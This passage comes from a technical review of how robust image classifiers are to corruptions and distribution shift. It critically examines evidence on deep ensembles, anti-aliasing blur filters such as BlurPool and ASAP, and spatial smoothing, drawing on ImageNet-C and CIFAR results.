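The ImageNet-C comparison also lacks a plain average of the same networks, so it cannot separate the benefit of mixing architectures from the benefit of the learned combination. CORE-STACK+ may well be more robust than a deep ensemble, since it is more accurate on clean images. But these numbers are weak evidence of how much more robust it is, and they cannot be compared with mCE scores from other papers.

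### Are ensembles more robust than their clean accuracy predicts?

All the comparisons so far compare an ensemble with a smaller or less accurate model. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether ensembles have effective robustness, meaning that an ensemble does better on shifted images than a single network that performs equally well on clean images.

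They reused the 78 ordinary ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues collected and 137 CIFAR-10 models from Miller and colleagues. They also trained five copies each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and obtained five copies each of three architectures for ImageNet. They formed five four-member ensembles per architecture by leaving out one copy at a time. They plotted clean performance against shifted performance for single networks and ensembles together. If ensembles were especially robust, their points would lie on the better side of the line through the single networks.

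On ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected ImageNet pictures, the fitted lines for single networks and for ensembles were almost identical, and each accounted for more than 99% of the variation in error. Abe and colleagues saw the same overlap for NLL and Brier score, although the relationship for NLL was less linear. This matters because many of the reported benefits of ensembles are in their predicted probabilities. On shifted pictures, an ensemble's NLL was better than its members', but no better than expected of a single network with an equally good NLL on clean pictures.

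For ImageNet-C, Abe and colleagues plotted results for brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise at severities 1, 3 and 5. At high severities, some single networks were far from a straight line, but the ensembles still overlapped heavily with the single networks. Abe and colleagues drew the same conclusion for all four corruptions. They did not plot blurs or JPEG compression on ImageNet-C. Their regression tables cover only test sets of new photographs, so the ImageNet-C result rests on visual comparison of the plots.

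The visual overlap in the plots is evidence against a large advantage for ensembles, but it can't rule out a small one. At severity 5 the single networks are so widely scattered that an ensemble 1 or 2 points better than expected would still fall among them.

Sakai and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on more corruption types. Averaged over the five severities, their standard ensemble was 71.6% accurate and their single network 68.9%, a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 1.9 on clean pictures. But on the logit scale, which Taori and colleagues used to fit their trend, the ensemble gained less on corrupted pictures (0.13) than on clean ones (0.23). If ordinary networks gained equally on both, which would be a slope of 1, a single network with the ensemble's clean accuracy would reach about 73.5% on corrupted pictures, more than the ensemble did. The true slope for these networks is unknown,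 but the ensemble would be above the trend only if the slope were less than about 0.6.

Mohammad's results suggest the opposite. The deep ensemble in that paper is 0.5 points more accurate than the best single network on clean images, and its mCE is 5.5 points lower. For that gain in clean accuracy, the trend across the five ResNets discussed earlier would predict a gain of only about 1 point in corrupted accuracy. If the ensemble's five members were copies of the best single network, which would fit the stated amount of computation, its lower mCE would be evidence of considerable effective robustness. But the paper does not identify the members, and the problems with its mCE make it a poor basis for rejecting the larger study's conclusion.

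### One larger network in place of four

Abe and colleagues also compared individual pairs, such as an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble was 94.26% accurate and the wider network 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of new images collected by Recht and colleagues, the accuracies were 86.10% and 86.26%.

The two approaches also helped on largely the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved the Brier score over a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on clean images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Improvements from two different ensembles, or from two different single networks, were about as strongly correlated.

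Other pairs match less closely. An ensemble of GoogLeNets was less accurate than the wide network on clean pictures (93.7% vs. 94.3%) but slightly more accurate on CINIC-10 (69.1% vs. 68.8%), a test set with the same ten categories that includes shrunken ImageNet pictures. An ensemble of VGG-11s was about 1 point less accurate than the wide network on both test sets. So individual pairs can depart from the trend by around a point in either direction. None of these pairs was tested on corrupted copies.

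### What disagreement between members measures

The usual explanation for the robustness of ensembles is that members disagree more on unfamiliar pictures, which warns the ensemble to be less confident. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. For a prediction with probabilities *p*ᵢ, they define uncertainty as

$$U(p)=1-\sum_i p_i^2,$$

which is zero when one category has all the probability. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction is then exactly

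$$U(\bar p)=\text{average }U\text{ of the members}+\text{variance between the members}.$$

Suppose two members give a picture probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction is (0.7, 0.3), with an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 between 0.42 and 0.34 is the variance between the members, 0.04 for each category.

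The Brier score improves by the same 0.08. If the first category is correct, the members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26, and the ensemble's is 0.18. In general, the ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly the variance between them, so more disagreement means a larger improvement over that average. It remains open whether corruption produces additional disagreement that a single network's own uncertainty would not reveal.

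Fort and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree more on corrupted images, and Abe and colleagues saw the same on shifted data. Abe and colleagues then compared clean and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain, and found nearly the same disagreement on both, with differences of a few percent in most cases. Shifted test sets produce more disagreement mainly because they contain more images on which each network alone is uncertain.

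The result was less consistent on synthetic corruptions than on new photographs. For example, for DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5, disagreement rose considerably at the same level of individual uncertainty. Abe and colleagues treat such cases as sporadic and give more weight to the new photographs. That is reasonable for their general conclusion, but it leaves open whether disagreement carries extra information under severe noise.

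### Calibration as a possible exception

On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had lower ECE than single networks after adjusting for ECE on clean images. On CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, the two groups mostly overlapped. Even the CIFAR-10.1 result is hard to interpret, because a single network's ECE on clean images poorly predicts its ECE on shifted ones, so there is no reliable trend to compare the ensembles against.

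Abe and colleagues therefore preferred a related score, calculated by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root. In the earlier example, where 60 predictions have a gap of 0.10 and 40 have none, the ECE is 0.06 and the new score is √(0.6 × 0.01), or about 0.077. Scores on CIFAR-10 (clean) and CINIC-10 (shifted) were strongly related, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, one straight line explained only about a tenth of the variation, because the architectures fell into two groups. The claim that ensembles bring no special calibration benefit is therefore less well supported on ImageNet than the claim about accuracy.

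This is consistent with the large reductions in ECE that Ovadia and colleagues found, because they compared an ensemble with a single network of the same type as its members, while Abe and colleagues compared it with single networks that performed as well as the ensemble on clean images. Someone who can't train a better single network can still expect an ensemble to be better calibrated under corruption than the network they have.

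### Equal accuracy is not equal cost

Abe and colleagues matched models by performance, so a single network that equals a given ensemble may need more or less computation than the ensemble. They note that such a network is not always easy to find. They still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network on both clean and shifted images.

Ovadia and colleagues tested more directly whether the ensemble's advantage came simply from its greater capacity. They doubled the number of filters in every layer of their CIFAR-10 network, both with and without dropout. Under medium to severe corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples a network's weights and computation, while five separate networks, which gave most of the ensemble's benefit, need five times as much as one original network. In this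 experiment, extra computation clearly helped more when used for separate networks than for width.

Abe and colleagues' result concerns single networks that have already reached the ensemble's clean performance, while Ovadia and colleagues' result shows that making a network larger does not guarantee that it gets there. Increasing depth can work better than increasing width did in that test. In Taori and colleagues' collection, going from a 50-layer to a 152-layer ResNet raised accuracy by 2.2 points on clean images and 6.2 points on corrupted ones.

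A fair comparison would require training an ensemble and several larger networks of the same family with the same total computation, and testing them all on every corruption type. None of these studies does this on ImageNet-C. The Packed-Ensembles study comes close, but on clean images. Its ensembles had a larger advantage over a single network with ResNet-50 than with the smaller ResNet-18, so whether an ensemble gains more than a larger network probably depends on how much computation is available.

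Training time matters as well as total computation. Ensemble members can train at the same time on separate machines, while splitting one large network across machines requires much more communication between them. Sakai and colleagues needed 10.4 hours to train ten ResNet-18s one after another on one graphics card, and 3.6 hours for their Noisy Deep Ensemble. With ten cards, the standard ensemble would take about an hour. The noisy version would take slightly longer, because its members can't start until the parent network has finished.

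An ensemble runs several networks on every image, so for a camera that runs continuously, the extra computation may soon exceed any computation saved in training.

### Members that specialise

Ensemble members can be made different on purpose, rather than through random starts, so that each handles a different kind of corruption. In *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions With Frequency Biased Models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) combine two networks. One is intended to be robust to high-frequency corruptions, such as noise, which change from pixel to pixel, and the other to low-frequency corruptions, such as fog, which change gradually across the picture. For the first network, they add a training penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring points of its feature maps. They report better accuracy on corrupted pictures without a loss on clean ones.

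Whether averaging two specialists works depends on how each performs outside its speciality. Suppose a noisy picture shows a bus, the only other possible label is "truck", and the noise specialist gives "bus" a probability of 0.9. If the fog specialist is unsure and gives "bus" 0.4, the average is 0.65 and the pair is right. If the fog specialist is confidently wrong and gives it 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the pair is wrong, although the noise specialist alone would have been right. A weighting network like the one Dodge and Karam added to their specialists is one way to address this problem.

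Mixing different kinds of networks does not seem to be enough to move an ensemble off the trend that single networks follow. Abe and colleagues grouped their existing models by clean accuracy and formed ensembles of four at random within each group, so that the ensembles mixed architectures and training methods. These ensembles followed the same trend as single networks and as ensembles of identical architectures. The few networks they tested with MC dropout, or with a method that trains one network to classify several images at once, also followed it.

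Wenzel and colleagues mention concurrent work in which searching for good combinations of architectures improved predictions under distribution shift. The two findings are compatible, because a well-chosen mixture can outperform an ordinary ensemble on both clean and shifted images and still lie on the trend.

Unlike these mixtures, specialists are trained for particular kinds of corruption. Such training can raise even a single network above the trend, as AugMix did for ResNet-50, so a gain from two specialists need not come from combining them. A fair test of specialisation would compare the pair with two networks that each received both kinds of training, using the same total compute. If the specialists were more accurate, specialisation would be the likely reason. If the two pairs were equally accurate, the training would explain the gain, and ordinary averaging would work just as well.

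## What does blurring before downsampling do to clean and corrupted accuracy?

Blurring a single network's feature maps with fixed filters just before downsampling them usually raises clean accuracy by up to 1 percentage point and corrupted accuracy by about 1 to 3 points, with little extra computation. Some papers report larger gains, but they compare networks that were trained differently. In one case, a matched comparison shows that the blur accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement.

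### What aliasing is

*Spatial frequency* describes how quickly values change across an image or feature map. A clear sky contains mostly low frequencies, while fur, small print and noise contain many high ones. The highest frequency a grid can represent is that of a pattern that alternates at every point, such as 1, 0, 1, 0.

Downsampling by two keeps every second value, which for this pattern gives 1, 1, 1. If the pattern shifts by one step, so that it starts with 0, downsampling gives 0, 0, 0. The stripes become a flat bright area in the first case and a flat dark area in the second. This effect, called aliasing, occurs when detail too fine for the smaller grid turns into a coarser pattern that the original did not contain. Averaging each value with its neighbour before downsampling gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 whether the pattern starts with 1 or 0. This removes the stripes, which the smaller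 grid could not have shown anyway, and keeps the average brightness correct.

By the sampling theorem, a grid needs at least two points for each repetition of a pattern. A pattern must therefore repeat no more often than every four points to survive downsampling by two. An ideal filter would remove everything finer and leave the rest alone, but it would have to be as wide as the feature map. Practical filters are much shorter. A common one multiplies three neighbouring values by 1, 2 and 1 and divides the sum by 4. If a wave repeats every *n* points, this filter multiplies its strength by

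$$\frac{1+\cos(2\pi/n)}{2}.$$

A five-point filter with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, each divided by 16, is equivalent to applying the three-point filter twice, so each of its factors is the square of the corresponding three-point factor.

| Pattern repeats every | Strength left by three-point filter | Strength left by five-point filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points | 0.25 | 0.06 |
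| 4 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 points | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The longer filter removes more of the three-point pattern, which would cause aliasing, but it also further weakens the eight-point pattern, which the smaller grid could have kept. Every blur filter involves this compromise.

### Which corruptions change fine detail?

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted each clean picture from its corrupted copy and calculated which frequencies the difference contained. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while ordinary pictures consist mainly of low ones, so the noise has a larger share of high frequencies than the pictures do. Many blurs mostly remove high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies.

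A network that relies less on fine detail should therefore do better on noise and worse on fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a filter in front of it that removed the high frequencies from every picture. It was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise (49.0% vs. 44.9%), pixelation (67.9% vs. 58.3%) and glass blur (60.0% vs. 41.9%). It was less accurate on fog (40.3% vs. 57.2%), contrast (34.7% vs. 44.5%) and clean pictures (70.8% vs. 76.2%). Its average accuracy over the 12 corruption types they tested was only 1.5 points higher.

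The opposite filter, which removes low frequencies, raised accuracy on fog to 64.6% and on contrast to 49.1%, but lowered it on the other ten corruption types. According to the paper's text, this filter harms performance on all corruptions, which is true of the paper's CIFAR-10 results but not of these ImageNet results.

Frequency does not fully explain how robust a network is to a corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the content of images is in the low frequencies.

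High frequencies are useful too. Networks trained on pictures with only high frequencies left, which people can hardly see, still reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet. Blurring the picture discards this information before the network can use it, while blurring feature maps just before downsampling lets the earlier layers use it first.

### BlurPool

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) introduced BlurPool, the best-known version of blurring before downsampling. Many networks downsample by max pooling, which takes the largest value in a small window and then moves the window two steps. BlurPool instead takes the maximum at every position, blurs the results, and then keeps every second one.

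His example is the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary max pooling with a window of two values gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but 1, 1, 1, 1 if the signal is shifted by one step. With the three-point filter applied before downsampling, the output is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it, so the two still differ, but by much less.

BlurPool handles a convolution that moves two steps at a time in the same way. It computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero), blurs the result and then downsamples. In ResNets, Zhang left the first convolution unchanged, because applying it at every position of a full-size picture would take too much computation.

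Blurring before downsampling was meant to keep predictions stable when a picture moves slightly, and it did. With the five-point filter, a ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of a picture the same category 2.1 percentage points more often, while doubling the number of layers added only 0.6 points. The filters also raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring removes information and could be expected to lower it. Zhang attributed the gain to regularisation, meaning that the blur keeps the network from fitting its training pictures too closely.

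Blurring before downsampling does not always improve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the five-point filter raised the consistency of a VGG network trained on randomly shifted images from 96.6% to 98.4%, but lowered its accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%.

On ImageNet-C, the average error of the ResNet-50 fell from 60.6% to 59.5% with a two-point filter, 58.4% with a three-point filter and 58.1% with a five-point filter. The mCE fell from 76.4 to 73.4 with the five-point filter. Zhang reports larger gains on noise and pixelation, and finds it interesting that "low-frequency" corruptions such as defocus and zoom blur improved as well. This is less surprising under Yin and colleagues' definition, which classifies a corruption by the frequencies it changes. A blurred picture contains mostly low frequencies, but blurring changes the high ones.

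### Filters that vary within the network

A fixed filter blurs edges and flat areas equally. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) replace it with filters that the network predicts from its feature maps. At each downsampling step, a small convolutional layer predicts the filter weights for every location, so the network can blur strongly in one place and hardly at all in another. The layer predicts separate filters for eight groups of feature maps, because some maps respond to edges and others to patches of colour. A softmax ensures that each filter computes a weighted average.

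A ResNet-101 had a clean accuracy of 77.7% without filters, 78.4% with a fixed 3 by 3 blur and 79.0% with the learned filters. In a smaller test with ResNet-18, learning one filter for the whole picture was no better than a fixed blur (both 66.7%), but a filter that varied by location reached 67.7%. The benefit therefore came from adapting the filter to the content, not just from learning its weights. The learned filters increased the time a ResNet-101 took to classify one picture from 4.3 to 6.4 milliseconds.

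To test unfamiliar pictures, Zou and colleagues used single video frames rather than ImageNet-C, and accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.9%. Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021) later used ImageNet-C to compare several filters in a ResNet-101, in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*. They call their score mCE, but it is the plain average error over 17 corruption types. This error was 61.1% without filters, 58.5% with BlurPool and 58.0% with the learned filters.

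Hossain and colleagues also proposed a network that learns one blur strength per downsampling layer. It must blur more strongly in deeper layers because they found that deeper feature maps contain more high frequencies. They also replaced the ReLU with a function that levels off for large values, since the ReLU can create new high frequencies after a blur has removed the old ones. This combination lowered the average error to 56.4% and raised clean accuracy from 77.4% to 81.5%.

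### Blurring only where the network cannot learn to

A convolutional layer with 3 by 3 weights can learn to blur if that helps, but a layer with 1 by 1 weights cannot, because it never combines a point with its neighbours. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) used this difference to decide where a network needs a fixed blur filter.

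For each downsampling step, they traced the signal back to the last ReLU or the last point where a skip connection joined the main path. Both can add high frequencies, which only the layers between that point and the downsampling step can remove. In a ResNet, the weak spots are the *strided skip connections*. When a block of layers halves the resolution, its skip connection must do the same, and it uses a 1 by 1 convolution that reads only one point in four.

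Vasconcelos and colleagues also blur before the ReLU, whereas Zhang's BlurPool blurs after it. They argue that the high frequencies the ReLU creates do no harm until the next downsampling step, and that the layers in between can use them.

The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 with a blur filter after different parts of the network, averaged over three training runs. Without a filter, the accuracy was 76.49%.

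| Location of the filter | 3-point filter (%) | 5-point filter (%) | 7-point filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided skip connections | 77.15 | 77.12 | 76.83 |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.88 | 76.83 | 76.74 |
| Max pooling | 76.56 | 76.43 | 76.35 |
| First convolution | 76.10 | 75.72 | 75.47 |
| All convolutional layers | 73.91 | 70.71 | 68.00 |

Blurring helps most at the skip connections, as the theory predicts. The first convolution has 7 by 7 weights, so it can already learn to blur, and an additional filter only removes information. Blurring at the skip connections, main path and max pooling together gave 77.47% accuracy. Blurring every layer was very harmful, and accuracy fell to 61.5% with the longest filter both before and after each convolution.

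EfficientNet-B0 is a useful check because all its downsampling layers have kernels of at least 3 by 3. Blurring raised its clean accuracy only from 76.40% to 76.65%, a much smaller gain than ResNet-50's, which again fits the theory.

However, the gain from blurring in the skip connections might come from extra information as much as from the absence of aliasing. An unfiltered skip connection discards three of every four points, whereas a blur filter lets all four contribute to the output. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether a wider view of the input was enough to improve accuracy in other layers, and it helped less than blurring or did harm. That test can't separate the two effects in a 1 by 1 layer, where most of the gain occurred.

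### How much of the improvement comes from the filters?

On ImageNet-C, the 2021 paper mainly compares its network with blur filters to the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich published. The network with filters has a lower mCE (70.0 versus 76.7) and a lower clean error (22.5% versus 23.9%). Its corruption error is lower for Gaussian noise (68 versus 80) but higher for motion blur (82 versus 78) and pixelation (81 versus 77). The two networks were trained with different code, so the comparison mixes the effect of the filters with that of the code.

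Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020) give the missing baseline in an earlier version of the work, *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*. They trained a ResNet-50 without filters, using their own code and the same 90 epochs (passes through the training set). The table combines the two versions, and its last four columns are corruption errors. RandAugment applies randomly chosen alterations to the training pictures.

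| ResNet-50 | Clean error (%) | mCE | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Pixelation | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 23.9 | 76.7 | 80 | 78 | 77 | 75 |
| BlurPool | 23.0 | 73.4 | 73 | 78 | 71 | 72 |
| New code, 90 epochs | 23.5 | 71.4 | 69 | 80 | 80 | 69 |
| New code and filters, 90 epochs | 22.5 | 70.0 | 68 | 82 | 81 | 62 |
| New code, 180 epochs | 22.6 | 71.2 | 70 | 79 | 81 | 69 |
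| RandAugment, 180 epochs | 22.8 | 67.4 | 60 | 76 | 86 | 67 |
| RandAugment and filters, 180 epochs | 21.6 | 65.5 | 59 | 75 | 82 | 65 |

Without any blur, mCE had already fallen by 5.3 points, and the filters contributed only 1.4 of the total 6.7-point fall. For Gaussian noise, 11 of the 12 points came from the change of code. Error on fog, which is not in the table, fell from 66 to 50 before the filters were added and did not change afterwards. Neither version explains why the new baseline is better. The cause may be different training settings or different preparation of the test images.

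The same problem affects the claim that these filters outperform BlurPool on ImageNet-C. The unfiltered network already had a lower mCE than BlurPool, 71.4 compared with 73.4. BlurPool lowered the mCE of its own baseline by 3.0 points, while the newer filters lowered theirs by 1.4. Even with the filters, the network's mCE of 70.0 is higher than the 68.2 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's ordinary ResNeXt-50.

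Frost accounts for about a third of the filters' remaining gain, where the score fell from 69 to 62. This large gain may be partly chance. Other combinations of filter locations, trained the same way, scored 67 to 69 on frost, and each score comes from a single network, the one of three with the median clean accuracy.

Much of the apparent harm to results on motion-blurred and pixelated images also came from the code. The filters themselves worsened results by 2 points on motion blur and 1 point on pixelation, but with RandAugment they improved them by 1 point and 4 points. In Hossain and colleagues' test, BlurPool lowered the error on pixelated images from 54.3% to 48.8% but slightly raised the error on motion-blurred images, from 60.2% to 61.3%. Blurring feature maps seems to help little with motion blur, and its effect on pixelation varies between set-ups.

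Adding the filters to RandAugment reduced mCE from 67.4 to 65.5, with a clean error of 21.6%. Vasconcelos and colleagues left out RandAugment alterations such as contrast and brightness, which overlap with the test corruptions. They state that the combination improves all 15 corruption types, but its pixelation score of 82 is worse than the published network's 77 and the new baseline's 81.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested where the filters and RandAugment help by dividing the frequencies of the test images into 16 bands and removing one band at a time. The network with filters was more accurate than the baseline whichever band was missing. The network trained with RandAugment was more accurate than the baseline when the lowest frequencies were missing and less accurate otherwise. The network with both was more accurate than the baseline in every case and had the largest gains. This suggests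 that the filters help in a way that RandAugment does not.

Longer training seems to provide some of the same benefit on clean images as the filters. The filters raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point after 90 epochs of training, but by only 0.4 points, from 77.36% to 77.76%, after 180 epochs without RandAugment.

### Removing high frequencies completely

Short blur filters reduce aliasing but do not eliminate it. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) avoid it altogether with a method called ASAP, which converts a feature map into its frequencies, discards those too high for the smaller grid and converts the rest back. A sharp cut-off leaves ripples around edges, so ASAP also weakens the remaining frequencies, more strongly the closer they are to the cut-off.

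On ImageNet, ASAP raises a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.9% to 77.1% and its corrupted accuracy from 40.8% to 50.8%. ResNet-18 gains 6.0 points on corrupted images with no change on clean ones. But the networks without ASAP came ready-trained from PyTorch, a software library, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the ASAP networks themselves, one per architecture. They followed each network's original training procedure, which may differ from PyTorch's. Since a change of code improved Vasconcelos and colleagues' mCE by 5.3 points without any filter, some of ResNet-50's 10-point gain may also come from something other than the filter.

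With ASAP, MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones, lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and gained 1.0 point on corrupted pictures. Removing all high frequencies can therefore be too much for some networks, unless the training procedure caused the loss.

The CIFAR-10 experiments are much better controlled, with the same settings for every network and five random seeds each.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary (%) | Clean accuracy, ASAP (%) | Corrupted accuracy, ordinary (%) | Corrupted accuracy, ASAP (%) |
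|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 75.7 | 78.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 79.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 71.6 |

The three ResNets gained 1.8 to 3.2 points of accuracy on corrupted images, several times the variation between seeds. MobileNet-v2 did not clearly benefit. An earlier alias-free method with a sharp cut-off did nearly as well as ASAP, within 0.6 points on every network, so most of the gain does not depend on removing the ripples.

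These conversions take time, and Grabinski and colleagues report that the earlier method roughly doubles training time. All the blurring studies here, including theirs, use only convolutional networks. Vasconcelos and colleagues' results on where to place the blur do not apply directly to vision transformers, because those have no strided skip connections.

### Is the gain more than clean accuracy would predict?

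For ImageNet, the table compares each gain in corrupted accuracy with the gain expected from the change in clean accuracy. The expected gain is a rough estimate from the trend line fitted earlier to the five ordinary ResNets in Taori and colleagues' results. The figures for Vasconcelos and colleagues are approximate because they are converted from mCE.

| Comparison | Clean gain (points) | Corrupted gain (points) | Gain predicted by the line (points) |
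|---|---|---|---|
| BlurPool, ResNet-50 (Zhang) | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| BlurPool, ResNet-101 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Learned filters, ResNet-101 (Hossain and colleagues) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Depth-dependent blur and new activation, ResNet-101 (Hossain and colleagues) | 4.1 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Selected locations, ResNet-50 (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
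| Selected locations with RandAugment, ResNet-50 (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| ASAP, ResNet-50 (Grabinski and colleagues) | 1.3 | 10.0 | 1.9 |

In both studies, BlurPool gained more on corrupted pictures than the line predicts. The excess is only 1 to 3 points, which is within the range of differences between ordinary networks. Zhang's results make chance a less likely explanation, though, because his three filters raised clean accuracy by similar amounts while the gain in corrupted accuracy grew with filter length, from 1.1 to 2.2 to 2.5 points.

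The methods that raised clean accuracy most did not improve corrupted accuracy by more than their clean accuracy would predict. Zou and colleagues' learned filters improved a ResNet-101 on corrupted images by about the predicted amount. Hossain and colleagues' own method gained less than predicted, although its clean accuracy lies beyond the range used to fit the line.

Whether the filters at selected locations add robustness beyond their gain in clean accuracy depends on the comparison. They fall slightly short of the line, but they do better against an unfiltered network in the ImageNet-C table that was trained for 180 epochs. That network's clean error is 22.6%, almost the same as the filtered network's 22.5% after 90 epochs. The filtered network's mCE is 1.2 points lower, or about 0.9 points of average error. About 0.5 of those 1.2 points come from the doubtful frost result, so any added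 robustness is small.

The CIFAR-10 experiments with ASAP are the best evidence that blurring adds robustness. In the three ResNets, accuracy under corruption rose by about 2 to 3 points, while clean accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points, far too little to explain the gain. The experiments do not show whether reduced aliasing caused it, because removing high frequencies also averages neighbouring points, which might help in the same way as averaging the predictions of several networks.

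## How does spatial smoothing work, and does it behave like an ensemble?

In *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, Park and Kim (2021) argue that blur layers help because averaging neighbouring points of a feature map has much the same effect as averaging several networks. Their blur layer, *spatial smoothing*, raises the accuracy of ResNets on clean images by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and in one small network it also helps on corrupted images. They have fairly good evidence that smoothing works, but much weaker evidence that it works as an ensemble.

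### Bounding, then averaging

The layer first limits the size of the values in the feature map, replacing each value *z* with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t\tanh(z/t)\big).$$

The function tanh is S-shaped and stays between −1 and 1, so positive values much smaller than *t* hardly change and large ones level off at *t*. The ReLU turns negative values into zero. The layer then replaces each point with the average of a 2 by 2 block of points, and the block moves one point at a time. Park and Kim put one such layer, which has no trainable weights, before each of the network's usual downsampling steps.

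Suppose a block contains the values 12, 0, 3 and −2, and *t* is 10. Bounding turns them into about 8.3, 0, 2.9 and 0, which average 2.8. With a ReLU alone, the average would be (12 + 0 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 3.75. If the first value were 100 instead of 12, the bounded average would be 3.2 and the ReLU average would be 25.75, so bounding keeps a single point from dominating the average.

Accuracy rose with larger values of *t*, but the networks also became more overconfident. Park and Kim chose *t* = 10 because it gave the lowest NLL.

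### From several networks to neighbouring points

Park and Kim start from *Bayesian neural networks*, which treat the weights as uncertain and average the predictions of many plausible sets of weights for the same image. They most often use MC dropout, and they say good results can take up to fifty runs.

Earlier work by Park, Lee and Kim reduced this computation for video. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the network can process each frame once and average the result with its predictions for recent frames, giving older frames less weight. Park and Kim tested this on road-scene videos, where the network labels every pixel. Fifty dropout samples per frame gave an NLL of 0.298, while one sample per frame, averaged over time, gave 0.273. Adding spatial smoothing lowered these to 0.284 and 0.260. Accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 92.6%.

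Neighbouring points of a feature map usually cover nearly the same part of the picture. Park and Kim treat the value at each point as the probability that some feature is present there, multiplied by a constant. Bounding the values makes this interpretation possible, since a probability can't be negative or grow without limit. Averaging four neighbouring points then resembles averaging four predictions for slightly different inputs.

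The analogy between spatial smoothing and an ensemble is imperfect. Smoothing averages neighbouring points, which are computed with the same weights from slightly different parts of the image, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble have different weights and take the same image as input.

Park and Kim also argue that neighbouring points must be related even if the input is pure noise, because convolution windows overlap. The overlap makes neighbours correlated, but not necessarily similar. For a row of independent random values and a convolution with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the covariance of two neighbouring outputs is (*w*₁*w*₂ + *w*₂*w*₃) times the variance of the input. Weights of 1, 2 and 1 give a correlation of 4/6, or 0.67, but weights of 1, −2 and 1, which respond to thin lines, give −0.67, so a high value tends to have low neighbours.

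### Results on clean images

The table shows Park and Kim's results for single networks without dropout. Each cell gives the figure without smoothing, then the figure with it.

| Network and test set | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.9 → 78.9 | 0.886 → 0.863 | 0.050 → 0.044 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.9 → 80.7 | 0.835 → 0.834 | 0.089 → 0.093 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.3 → 70.6 | 1.210 → 1.183 | 0.016 → 0.012 |
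| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.0 → 76.9 | 0.949 → 0.916 | 0.030 → 0.035 |
| ResNeXt-50, ImageNet | 77.7 → 78.0 | 0.919 → 0.907 | 0.036 → 0.046 |

ResNet-50 gained 0.9 points on ImageNet with spatial smoothing, about the same as with BlurPool. In a network with dropout, smoothing slowed ImageNet training by about 11%, from 755 to 675 images a second.

Park and Kim made 20 such comparisons, covering ten pairs of network and dataset, each with and without MC dropout. Smoothing raised accuracy in all 20 and lowered NLL in 19. However, calibration, measured by ECE, got worse in 11 of the 20, including five of the six on ImageNet, even though Park and Kim describe smoothing as improving accuracy and uncertainty at the same time. They mention the worse calibration only for ResNet-50, as a peculiarity, and attribute it to a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

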